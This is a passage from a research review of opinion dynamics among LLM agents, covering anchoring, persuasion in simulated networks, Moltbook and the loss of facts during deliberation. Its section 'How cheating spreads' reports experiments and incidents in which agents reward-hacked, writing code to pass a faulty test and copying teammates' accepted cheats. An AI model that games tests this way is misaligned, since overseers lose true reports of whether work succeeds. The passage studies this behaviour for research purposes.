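Opinions can also leave their starting range without an anchor. Liu and colleagues found that agents in moral debates grew more confident whether or not they changed their minds, and an agent could likewise grow more confident in a diagnosis it has repeated five times. An ideal reasoner combining independent evidence can also leave the range, which averaging doesn't allow. If two doctors start from even odds and each reaches 60% on independent evidence, together they should be about 69% sure, higher than either was alone. Copies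 of one model reading the same symptoms have little independent evidence to pool, but they may treat each other's agreement as independent evidence. Pokharel and Dantu didn't run agents alone, so they can't separate these possibilities.

The anchor also does not seem to represent medical knowledge. Llama's groups ended with the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, while groups of the other two models, whose opinions moved less, did so in 57%.

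### Discussions that fit the older rule

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* that opinion formation among agents is largely consistent with Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. Five copies of a model spent 20 rounds discussing "What kind of person is Noah?", a question meant to be about nobody in particular. Each started with a different attitude, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers used a program to score how positive or negative each message was, then fitted the rule to the scores.

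| Model | Susceptibility | Weight on its own current opinion | Fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.65 |

With a susceptibility of 0.82, an agent takes 18% of its next opinion from its first opinion and 82% from an average of everyone's current opinions, including its own. The peers' share is therefore smaller than 82%, and multiplying the columns puts it at roughly 60 to 75%, depending on the model. That is still far more influence than the sealed monologues of Jang and colleagues would suggest.

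The prompts help explain the fit. In every round, He and colleagues told the agents to "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to telling them to average. In the runs for the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, they also kept each agent's first opinion in its prompt. Agents that follow these instructions will fit the rule even if they would behave differently without them.

The error can also be low because the agents have stopped changing their opinions. Once all agents agree, any weighted average of their opinions predicts the next round correctly. For each model, the researchers fitted 25 parameters to 95 scores from one discussion, and they didn't test the fit on another.

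The estimates changed when the five models talked to one another. Mistral Large had the highest susceptibility of the five when each model talked only with copies of itself. In the mixed group it had the lowest, at 0.86, while the other four were at or near 1. The models also started that discussion with different attitudes, so the effect of the starting attitude can't be separated from the effect of the model. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that the numbers in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule depend on the question the agents receive. A susceptibility measured in one discussion is therefore not a fixed trait of the model.

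The study doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence for anchors. He and colleagues chose a topic on which the models were meant to have little opinion of their own, so there may have been no anchor far from the starting opinions to detect.

### A good fit without any peers

An update rule with a term for peer influence can fit a discussion well even when peers had little to do with the outcome. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) provides an example. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. Their personas included a rural mechanic who doubted that the cars were practical and an enthusiastic early buyer. After each round, every agent rated six statements, three on each side, and the researchers combined the ratings into an opinion from −1 to +1. In a control run, the agents answered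 the same questions 20 times and saw their own earlier opinions, but exchanged no messages.

The table shows the standard deviation of opinions, which started at 0.47. For four of the models, the no-discussion figures are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

| Model | Spread after discussion | Spread without discussion | Best-fitting rule for the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
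| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | Friedkin-Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Pull toward the ends of the scale |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | Pull toward one shared point |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Friedkin-Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | Friedkin-Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | No clear winner |

Friedkin and Johnsen's rule described discussions among Claude Opus 5 agents clearly better than the alternatives did, but those agents converged just as much when they only answered the questions again. Among GPT-4.1 agents, the spread of opinions fell modestly during discussion, from 0.47 to 0.34. These agents drifted apart without discussion, so the drop understates how much discussion brought them together. With Claude Sonnet 5, discussion kept the agents' opinions further apart than they would otherwise have been.

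The best-fitting rule also depended on the topic. When the agents discussed a four-day working week instead, the best fit changed to Friedkin and Johnsen's rule for Claude Sonnet 5 and to the rule with a pull toward the ends for Gemini. The ranking of the models by how far they converged changed much less between the two topics (correlation 0.83).

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the test on five of the models with stronger personas. Five agents were firmly for the subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five were firmly against. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side for all 20 rounds. After discussion, all of GPT-4.1's and Gemini's agents were still on their original side, but only 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 60% of Claude Opus 5's were. Repeated questioning can't explain these changes. Peer influence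 is the most likely cause, but agents in the control also wrote no arguments, and writing arguments shifted opinions in the Korean rooms even when nobody else read them.

### Drift toward the model default

If anchors exist, the obvious candidate is the model's default, the stance it reports with no persona and no discussion. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, were among the first to observe drift toward this default. They created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent received only the prompt "You are an American", so its ratings showed the model's own leaning. The agents rated the seriousness of each problem from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over 40 debates on each topic.

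The partisan agents drifted toward the third agent, which hardly moved. The model leaned toward the Democratic view on every topic but immigration, so the Republican agents moved the most. The partisans kept drifting in the same direction after Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the third agent. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in other models: Republican agents moved toward the neutral position, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed fairly stable.

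Averaging could explain why a Republican agent moves toward a Democratic one, but it can't easily explain why two Republican agents both became more moderate when they debated each other, with no moderate taking part. Two agents that only average their opinions should end up between their first ratings. Taubenfeld and colleagues note that human groups of like-minded partisans tend to become more extreme.

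They also changed the model's leaning directly by training Mistral 7B on a Republican agent's answers to 100 political questions, with 20 answers to each. The agent without a party had rated racism at 8.4. After training, its rating fell to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the strength and method of training. In debates using the trained model, the partisans' views shifted in the same direction, although their personas hadn't changed. This shows that the model's leaning affects what its agents say. But the training probably also changed how the model played both partisans before the debate began, so the result doesn't separate that change from drift during the debate.

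A more exact way to separate the pulls comes from Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. Pairs of agents discussed 12 statements, such as "Humans do possess free will", for five rounds. The researchers modeled each change of opinion as a sum of several pulls:

- toward the other agent's opinion
- toward a fixed point for that model and topic
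- toward "strongly agree", whatever the statement
- for the second speaker, toward the first speaker's opening opinion

They estimated the strength of each pull and let it fade over the rounds. To distinguish the second pull from the third, they also asked agents to rate the negated statement. Suppose an agent rates "vaccinations are necessary" at +1.8 on a scale from −2 to +2 and "vaccinations are not necessary" at −1.2. A consistent agent would give ratings of equal size and opposite sign. A position of +1.5 combined with a tilt of +0.3 toward agreeing would produce both ratings, since 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 and −1.5 + 0.3 = −1.2.

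In all six models, the fixed point for the topic explained more of the changes than any other pull, and it often lay close to the model's default. Llama 3.1 8B also tended strongly to agree, whereas Qwen2.5 7B tended to disagree. In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's pull was about as strong as the fixed point's, or stronger. But these two models changed their opinions least, so peers accounted for a larger share of a smaller total change.

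Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found much the same in networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents. They extended Friedkin and Johnsen's rule with a pull toward a single opinion, which is the same for all agents using the same model on the same topic. This cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Such a pull should matter most for the average, because the pulls between agents partly cancel out when opinions are averaged. A large improvement in predicting the average therefore doesn't imply that peers had little effect on individual agents.

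### Selective agreement

A drift toward a fixed point may also come from how agents treat each argument they hear. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues studied this in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, using populations of 140 agents running on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with 20 agents starting at each value.

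In each encounter, one agent stated its opinion and argued for it. The other could accept the argument and move one point closer, reject it and move one point away, or ignore it. DeGroot's rule doesn't include rejection, since its agents only move toward each other. The researchers ran each simulation for 30 rounds of 140 encounters. They did one set of ten runs with the statement that the ship is still the same and another with the statement that it is completely different.

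| Model | Statement: the same ship | Statement: a different ship |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Most agents agree | Most agents agree |
| Llama 3 8B | Most agents agree or mildly agree | Most agents mildly disagree |

Mistral's agents thus ended up endorsing two incompatible claims. They must have been moving toward agreement with whatever statement they were discussing, rather than toward a settled view about ships. Llama's agents leaned toward calling it the same ship under both wordings, as expected if they were pulled toward the model's own view.

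Cau and Pansanella's *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025) rejects sycophancy, in the sense of agents simply accepting what the last speaker argued, as an explanation. The paper's first version, by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), had named sycophancy as one of the agents' two main characteristics. Mistral's listeners accepted the argument more than 60% of the time when the speaker agreed with the statement more than the listener did, but as little as 20% of the time when the speaker agreed less. A listener that deferred to everyone would have accepted both about equally often. Llama's acceptance rates differed less, but in the same direction.

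Cau and colleagues also simulated simple agents that always accept, and most of these ended at "strongly disagree", unlike the language models. This comparison is weaker evidence against sycophancy between agents than the acceptance rates are. A rule that treats both ends of the scale alike should favor neither, so the simulation probably contains an asymmetry of its own, perhaps in how two agents that already agree affect each other. In a follow-up, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* by Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), agents that already agree keep their opinions. Mistral's agreement with both statements could still be sycophancy toward the prompt rather than toward the other agent.

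Populations that began split between the two extremes, or mostly at "strongly disagree", usually ended near the same place as those that began evenly spread. Under DeGroot's rule, by contrast, a population that mostly disagreed at the start would still mostly disagree at the end.

### What each explanation predicts

Selective agreement and a hidden anchor can produce the same drift. An agent that accepts only arguments pointing toward "agree" will move toward agreement as if an anchor were pulling it there. But only an anchor can cause this drift without arguments from other agents.

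Messages that misstate their author's opinion could also cause drift. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each model distorts opinions in its own way when it puts them into words. For instance, GPT models exaggerate in both directions, while Llama shifts everything downward. In groups that follow DeGroot's rule, these errors accumulate until the agents confidently agree on the wrong value. A pull toward each agent's initial opinion limits this accumulated error.

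Three changes to an experiment would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | All agents start on one side | Other agents removed | Statement negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, or yielding to whoever speaks | They stay within their starting range | No drift | Same position |
| Pull toward the model default | They move toward the default | Drift continues | Same position |
| Tendency to answer "agree" | They move toward agreement | Drift continues | Opposite position |
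| Selective agreement with the statement | They can leave the range | No drift | Opposite position |
| Distorted messages | They can leave the range | No drift | Depends on the distortion |

Averaging fails the first test as a complete explanation, because Taubenfeld's pairs of Republicans moderated each other and some of the Korean groups that began unanimous ended unanimous on the other side. The second test favors a default opinion or a tendency to agree, because opinions still drifted without other agents in both the Korean monologues and Claude Opus 5's repeated surveys. Firmly committed personas were the exception and changed sides only after a discussion. The third test gives different results for different models, as with Mistral and Llama in the ship example.

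The anchor may also be something other than the model's default. The Korean rooms usually moved toward the side that most personas favored, even on questions where the model without a persona gave the opposite answer. Given the self-anchoring that Jang and colleagues found, the anchor could also be the agent's own first speech. If that speech contradicts the agent's answer to the first probe, a researcher who records only the probes will see what looks like a hidden anchor.

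Researchers could check this by measuring the candidates in advance. They could ask the model for its stance without a persona and score each agent's first speech, then enter one or the other into the anchor rule as a known number. That would leave only *a* and *b* to estimate. It would also avoid the main weakness of the medical study, which had to estimate both the strength of the pull and its target from five rounds of answers.

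## How influence spreads through networks of agents

In a network, an agent can change its stance because it read a speaker's argument directly, because another agent repeated that argument, or for unrelated reasons. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the first two causes by recording everything each agent reads.

### A simulated social network

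The researchers took five small networks of Twitter accounts, each with 18 to 42 members, and kept only the pattern of who followed whom. The sparsest network had about 10% of the possible links, and the densest had 65%. They replaced each account with an agent running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agents spent ten rounds on one of 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections". In half of the runs, the most-followed agent was a persuader that argued for the statement. In the other half, a second persuader, relatively distant from the first, argued against it. With two repetitions of each combination, this gave

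2 setups × 5 networks × 4 models × 55 statements × 2 repetitions = 4,400 runs

Each round had the same steps:

1. The persuaders act first, usually by posting or commenting.
2. Each persuadee reads a feed of up to ten posts, with up to ten recent replies or reposts under each. Posts from accounts it follows are always candidates for the feed, and any other post has a 30% chance.
3. The persuadees all act at once. They can post, comment, repost, quote, like, report, follow, unfollow or do nothing.
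4. Every persuadee answers a stance probe with its feed still in view.

The persuadees' starting stances came from their positions in the network. The researchers calculated how closely each agent was connected to a persuader, counting indirect links. With one persuader, the closest agent started at 0.9 and the most distant at 0.1, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). With two persuaders, the starting stance was

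closeness to the persuader in favor / (closeness to the persuader in favor + closeness to the persuader against)

so an agent three times as close to the first as to the second started at 0.75. A persona consisted of little more than a sentence with this stance, such as "You somewhat agree with the statement".

### Measuring small changes of stance

The probe offers seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Like Dhayalkar, the researchers use the probability that the model assigns to each option, not just the option it picks. With the options numbered from 0 to 6 and p_k as the probability of option k,

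stance = (0·p_0 + 1·p_1 + … + 6·p_6) / 6

Suppose an agent gives 60% to "neutral" (option 3), 30% to "lean to agree" (4) and 10% to "somewhat agree" (5). Its stance is (1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5) / 6, or 0.58. If the probabilities become 50%, 30% and 20% in the next round, its stance rises to 0.62, although "neutral" is still its most likely answer. However, an agent that splits its probability evenly between the two extremes has the same stance, 0.5, as one that is firmly neutral.

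The simulator also logs every post and reply that an agent sees, with its author, how it reached the feed and the persuader it can be traced back to. An exposure is direct if a persuader wrote the text, and relayed if the persuader's position reaches the agent through another persuadee currently on that persuader's side.

### One persuader or two

The table shows the share of persuadees whose stance rose by at least 0.10 over the ten rounds. A rise means the persuadee moved toward the only persuader, or toward the one in favor if there was more than one.

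| Model | One persuader, densest network | One persuader, other networks | Two persuaders, densest network | Two persuaders, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

With one persuader, most agents in the four sparser networks moved toward its position. But every run had at least one persuader, so it is unclear how many agents would have moved without one. The personas also favored agreement with the statement. In the one-persuader runs, no persona disagreed with it, and an agent assigned a stance of 0.1 was told only that it had "no strong opinion yet".

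The researchers conclude that network density weakens a lone persuader and, when there are two persuaders, helps the one in favor. The first claim is doubtful because nearly all agents in the densest network already agreed with the lone persuader at the start, so their agreement could barely increase. The second claim doesn't have this problem, since starting stances centered on neutral when there were two persuaders. Still, only one of the five networks was dense, and something else about it could be responsible.

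When two persuaders competed, average stances ended close to the model default for each topic, higher on climate and economic policy than on cultural norms, such as whether children should always defer to their parents. The update rules that include a pull toward a fixed point would predict this, because two opposing persuaders roughly cancel each other out, leaving mainly that pull. In a small follow-up with the GPT models, the researchers negated the statement but kept every agent in its place. The direction of movement reversed in three of the four combinations of model and setup, which suggests that the content of a claim mattered more than its advocate's position in the network.

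Competition between two persuaders also seemed to make agents waver. Among GPT-4o agents, 58% started neutral and then oscillated, about three times the share with one persuader. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 70%. But the definition of oscillation is loose. An agent counts as oscillating if its changes add up to 0.10 over ten rounds and it reverses direction twice, which small random variation in its answers could produce. More agents also started near neutral when there were two persuaders, which could have raised the share too.

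### Direct and relayed exposure

To connect stance changes to what agents had read, the researchers fitted a regression in which each exposure adds a fixed amount to the agent's next change of stance:

change = constant + Σ (effect per exposure × number of exposures) + error

The sum includes direct and relayed exposures, counted separately for each persuader. The table shows the estimated change per exposure in runs with two persuaders.

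| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, in favor | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, against | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Relayed, in favor | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Relayed, against | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

An agent had about 50 direct exposures to each persuader during a run. Depending on the model, exposures to the persuader in favor add up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26, and exposures to the one against add up to a fall of 0.22 to 0.32, or roughly a sixth to a third of the scale. Since agents read both persuaders about equally often, the two effects mostly cancel out. Relayed posts against the statement, passed on by agents that had no instructions to persuade anyone, add up to a fall of 0.015 to 0.053.

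With one persuader, the estimates were close to zero and differed in sign between models. This is odd, because most agents in these runs moved toward the persuader. The first few posts may have persuaded them, with later posts adding nothing. Or much of the movement may have come from the personas or the agents' own posts, as it did in the Korean monologues.

### Why the regression doesn't prove influence

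The researchers didn't assign exposures at random. Agents choose whom to follow and what to comment on, and these choices affect what they see next. An agent that is already coming around to a position may follow another agent that advocates it and read more of that agent's posts. The reading would then be a result of the change in its view as well as a possible cause.

The starting stances make this harder to untangle, because an agent near the persuader in favor starts out agreeing with the statement and also tends to see more of that persuader's posts. If the agent starts at 0.8 and the model default is 0.6, it may drift down toward the default while reading dozens of posts in favor, which makes the posts look less persuasive than they are. If the default is 0.95, the agent may drift up instead, which makes the posts look more persuasive than they are.

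The researchers reran the regression with controls for the agent, round, network, topic and previous stance. The coefficient on direct exposure kept the same sign in all four models, but some of the relay estimates became indistinguishable from zero in one version. The controls make a simple artifact less likely, but they can't rule out every difference between agents that read more of a persuader and agents that read less. To rule those out, researchers would have to randomly assign starting stances or randomly hide some posts from some agents.

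### Changes that agents don't mention

Only 0.18% of the persuadees' messages stated a reversal of position and 0.11% a hardening, while 12.4% showed some softening. By the second or third round, 94% of their messages used a persuasion technique that a persuader had already used, such as an appeal to authority or to what other people think. Someone reading only the posts would see agents echoing the persuaders but miss most of the changes that the probe detected.

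A persuader's plans do not reliably show what it will write. Each persuader wrote down its strategy before acting. About 85% of these plans included pointing to other people's support, but only 50% of the resulting messages did.

### Conventions without a persuader

A group can also settle on something that nobody argued for. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in 2025 with agents that met in pairs and scored points if they independently chose the same name from a list. Whole populations came to use one name, although each agent knew only its own recent encounters. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them.

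In a made-up example, agents choose between names A and B, and each picks A half the time on its first turn. After a mismatch, an agent that chose B switches 60% of the time, while one that chose A switches 40% of the time. In 100 mismatches, A gains 60 agents and loses 40 on average. The population will probably end up using A, even though a test of each agent's first choice would show no bias.

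### Networks with different personalities

The personas in the persuasion experiment differed only in their stance. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) instead varied the personality mix of whole networks. Each network had 100 agents, which posted, replied and followed one another for 30 rounds and privately answered questions about their stance every five rounds. The 991 simulations mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, with other small open-weight models as a check.

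Making every agent highly agreeable brought opinions together. On gun control, the variance of stances fell from 1.34 to 0.30, and one typical run ended with 98 agents on the same side. The agreed position was also more extreme than the average stance in the baseline networks. Agreeable agents replied to one another more often, but only 25 of their 598 replies went to an agent on the opposing side, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline. Having fewer opponents explains only part of the drop, since there were still 4,069 opposing pairs of agents, compared with 4,892 in the baseline. Highly neurotic agents split into two lasting camps, with a variance of 2.71.

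The variety of personalities in a network mattered even more than their average. Opinions in varied networks were more widely spread but less divided into separate camps, while uniform networks became echo chambers in which agents mostly agreed. Raising openness increased polarization among disagreeable agents but reduced it among agreeable ones. This interaction also appeared in other models, although a few influential observations drive the estimate in the main model.

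These results don't isolate influence, because changing every agent's personality alters the agents' own answers as well as their reactions to others, and Bin Tareaf had no condition in which agents worked alone. The original probe also included each agent's previous answer and the average opinion in the posts it had seen. When Bin Tareaf removed this information, 29 of 36 effects kept their direction, but opinions became more extreme, so the probe had been keeping them closer to the average.

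The agents also privately estimated real-world statistics before and after they had a chance to discuss them. These estimates barely changed, although 38 of the 100 agents joined the discussions.

### How cheating spreads

The strongest evidence of transmission between agents in a network concerns cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments whose designs and predictions he fixed in advance. Agents received programming problems where one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass that test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer.

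In most experiments, Vaid controlled what an agent saw in a shared record of its teammates' work. The table shows how often agents cheated as he added cheats labeled "accepted" to the record.

| Model | None | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

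Agents probably copied a cheat for two reasons. One is that they thought cheating was allowed. With no example in view, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. A note that an audit had reversed the example cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The other reason is that the cheat showed agents how to pass the tests when honest code couldn't. That would explain why 34% of agents still cheated in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

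The cheater's example seemed to matter more than arguments. When the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 18. But once the cheat had been labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents also copied a teammate's cheat slightly more often than the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt (84 of 84 versus 72 of 84). But in the Shin-Kori test, a statement influenced an agent far more when it appeared to be the agent's own. An agent can learn from a teammate's accepted code what the checker will pass, but it gets no comparable evidence from another participant's comment on nuclear power.

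Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest agents. On one problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

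This last comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because cheating neighbors weren't randomly assigned. If an agent starts cheating on its own, a neighbor copies it, and it cheats again, it counts as an agent with a cheating neighbor even though it cheated first. Many agents must have started on their own, since the planted cheater had only six neighbors and the first 11% amounts to about 21 agents per network. Seeing honest code fail could have prompted some of them. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks broke the rule on a second problem.

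Similar cases have occurred outside planned experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents that learned to cheat from a shared library of accepted work. In another incident, agents exchanged exploits on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have brought together agents that were already misbehaving, as well as influencing them.

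### Does persuasion change later behavior?

In one of Vaid's tests, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the increase depended on seeing the original conversation.

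Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked whether a change in an agent's opinion carries over to unrelated work, an effect they call persuasion propagation. They argued against an agent's position on a topic such as online privacy, had it commit to the new position, and then gave it a research or coding task. Other agents had a neutral conversation of the same length or no conversation. The table shows average results for web research with GPT-4.1 nano.

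| Before the task | Time | Web addresses visited | Websites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 83 seconds | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Neutral conversation | 61 seconds | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Persuasion | 96 seconds | 5.2 | 2.4 |

Persuasion made agents take 56% longer and visit 16% more websites than a neutral conversation did. But agents that had no conversation also took longer and visited more websites than the neutral group. The neutral conversation therefore seems to have reduced the number of websites visited, while persuasion left it about the same as with no conversation.

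Whether the agent changed its opinion doesn't seem to have mattered either. Agents that had resisted the argument browsed about as much as those that had accepted it, and combinations of persona and persuasion technique that changed more opinions didn't produce larger changes in behavior. In a separate test, Jeong and colleagues wrote a belief into the prompt instead of persuading the agents. Agents told that they held the belief made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told that they rejected it. An opinion stated in the prompt can thus affect unrelated work.

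### Moltbook

Researchers can look for influence among far more agents on Moltbook, a site modeled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened in January 2026 and soon had more than a million registered agents. Each agent has its own instructions, and people are only supposed to watch.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether commenting on a post changes what an agent writes afterward. They converted posts to embeddings and calculated

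influence = similarity of the agent's next 20 posts to the target − similarity of its previous 20 posts to the target

A positive value means the agent moved toward the post it had commented on. The values centered on zero and looked much the same when the researchers substituted random posts from the same day. Votes didn't seem to matter either. If agents' later posts were closer to their own popular posts than to their unpopular ones, the difference was no larger than shuffling the scores would produce.

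This is good evidence against strong influence on what agents write about, but weaker evidence about their opinions. Embeddings capture topic better than stance, so posts for and against a carbon tax can have similar embeddings. An agent could also change its mind about a post and never write about the subject again.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a different conclusion about votes. Among 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less similar to their persona after their most popular post than before it. But agents' posts and comments became less like their personas over time anyway, and the study had no control, such as shuffled votes. Automated token-trading messages, which made up 57% of all posts in the data, may also have contributed to this result.

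Feng and colleagues also found that hostility clustered. In threads that opened with a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% elsewhere. Hostility may have spread from the post to the comments, or some topics may provoke hostility in both. About a third of the posts discussing the token-trading messages were complaints, which shows that agents reacted to others' behavior but not that any of them changed their opinions.

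Agents also had few conversations in which they could have persuaded each other. Two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 3% of interacting pairs commented on each other's posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that Moltbook is mostly a thin imitation of human exchange. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical regularities of human communities there, but agents that resemble human users could produce some of these even if they wrote independently.

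Popular topics are also weak evidence of influence. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that attention gathered around a few hubs and polarizing stories, but agents may crowd around the same story because they run on similar models. Feng and colleagues also cite an analysis that traced many of the site's viral episodes to people. To test for influence directly, the site's operators could hide a post from a random half of the agents that would otherwise have seen it, then ask both halves about its subject.

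## What happens to facts and minority views during discussion

Agents that influence one another often end up agreeing, but their agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is well supported. They can agree because they run on the same model, because they read the same transcript, or because one made a mistake that the others copied. As they converge, they may drop the facts that had led them to disagree.

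### What five agreeing agents are worth

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If they answer independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 98.6%

Now suppose that on half of all questions, the five agents give one shared answer, because they learned the same fact or the same misconception in training. On the other half, they still answer independently. Then

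all five right: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ = 0.434

all five wrong: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.151

A unanimous answer is now right 74% of the time (0.434 / (0.434 + 0.151)). One agent alone is right 70% of the time, and two independent agents that agree are right 84% of the time. Agreement among the five agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones.

The formula that Batra and colleagues used for three voters extends to any number *k*:

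effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In the example, the correlation ρ between the agents' errors is 0.5, which gives 1.7 effective agents when their answers are averaged. A unanimous vote is worth even less, about 1.2 independent agents, because agents are most likely to be unanimous when their answers aren't independent.

Real panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. About half of these mistakes involved the label "contradiction", which the judges used too often.

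Discussion increases this correlation. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), each judge on a panel saw the verdicts of six peers, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. After one round, hardly any disagreement remained.

### Following facts through a discussion

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups whose members each held different facts about a decision. As *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) recounts, such groups often fail because they rely on the facts that everyone already shares. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a similar test for agents called DelibTrace:

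1. GPT-5 splits the background of an issue into atomic facts, short statements that each express one piece of information. After it merges similar ones, about 12 remain for an ethics case and 16 for a news story.
2. GPT-5 marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. About eight facts per issue are critical.
3. It sorts the facts into four overlapping perspectives of five or six facts each, so that every fact appears in at least one.
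4. Each agent receives one perspective and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes a post that mentions all its facts.
5. In three rounds, the agents read other posts and rewrite their own in one paragraph. After each round, GPT-5 checks which facts the posts still contain.

Wan and colleagues used 710 personal disputes from the Reddit collection Scruples and 1,044 news stories. When human annotators chose which of two facts was critical, they agreed with GPT-5 in 77% of cases, so the labels are only moderately reliable.

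In one dispute, the narrator has repeatedly reminded a boyfriend to renew a passport that expired in May 2018. The couple have booked a trip abroad, and the narrator plans to stop reminding him and to travel alone if he misses the deadline. One agent received six facts and had to argue that the narrator was wrong. Its opening post mentioned the expiry date, the reminders and the arguments about them. By the second round, its post mentioned only "repeated reminders" and a shared trip, not the passport. It had kept two of its six facts and picked up one from another agent. In the third round, it conceded that the narrator's choice "isn't wrong".

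### How many facts survive

The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds. In the chain, each agent read only the posts of the agents next to it.

| Model | Ethics, all connected | Ethics, chain | News, all connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
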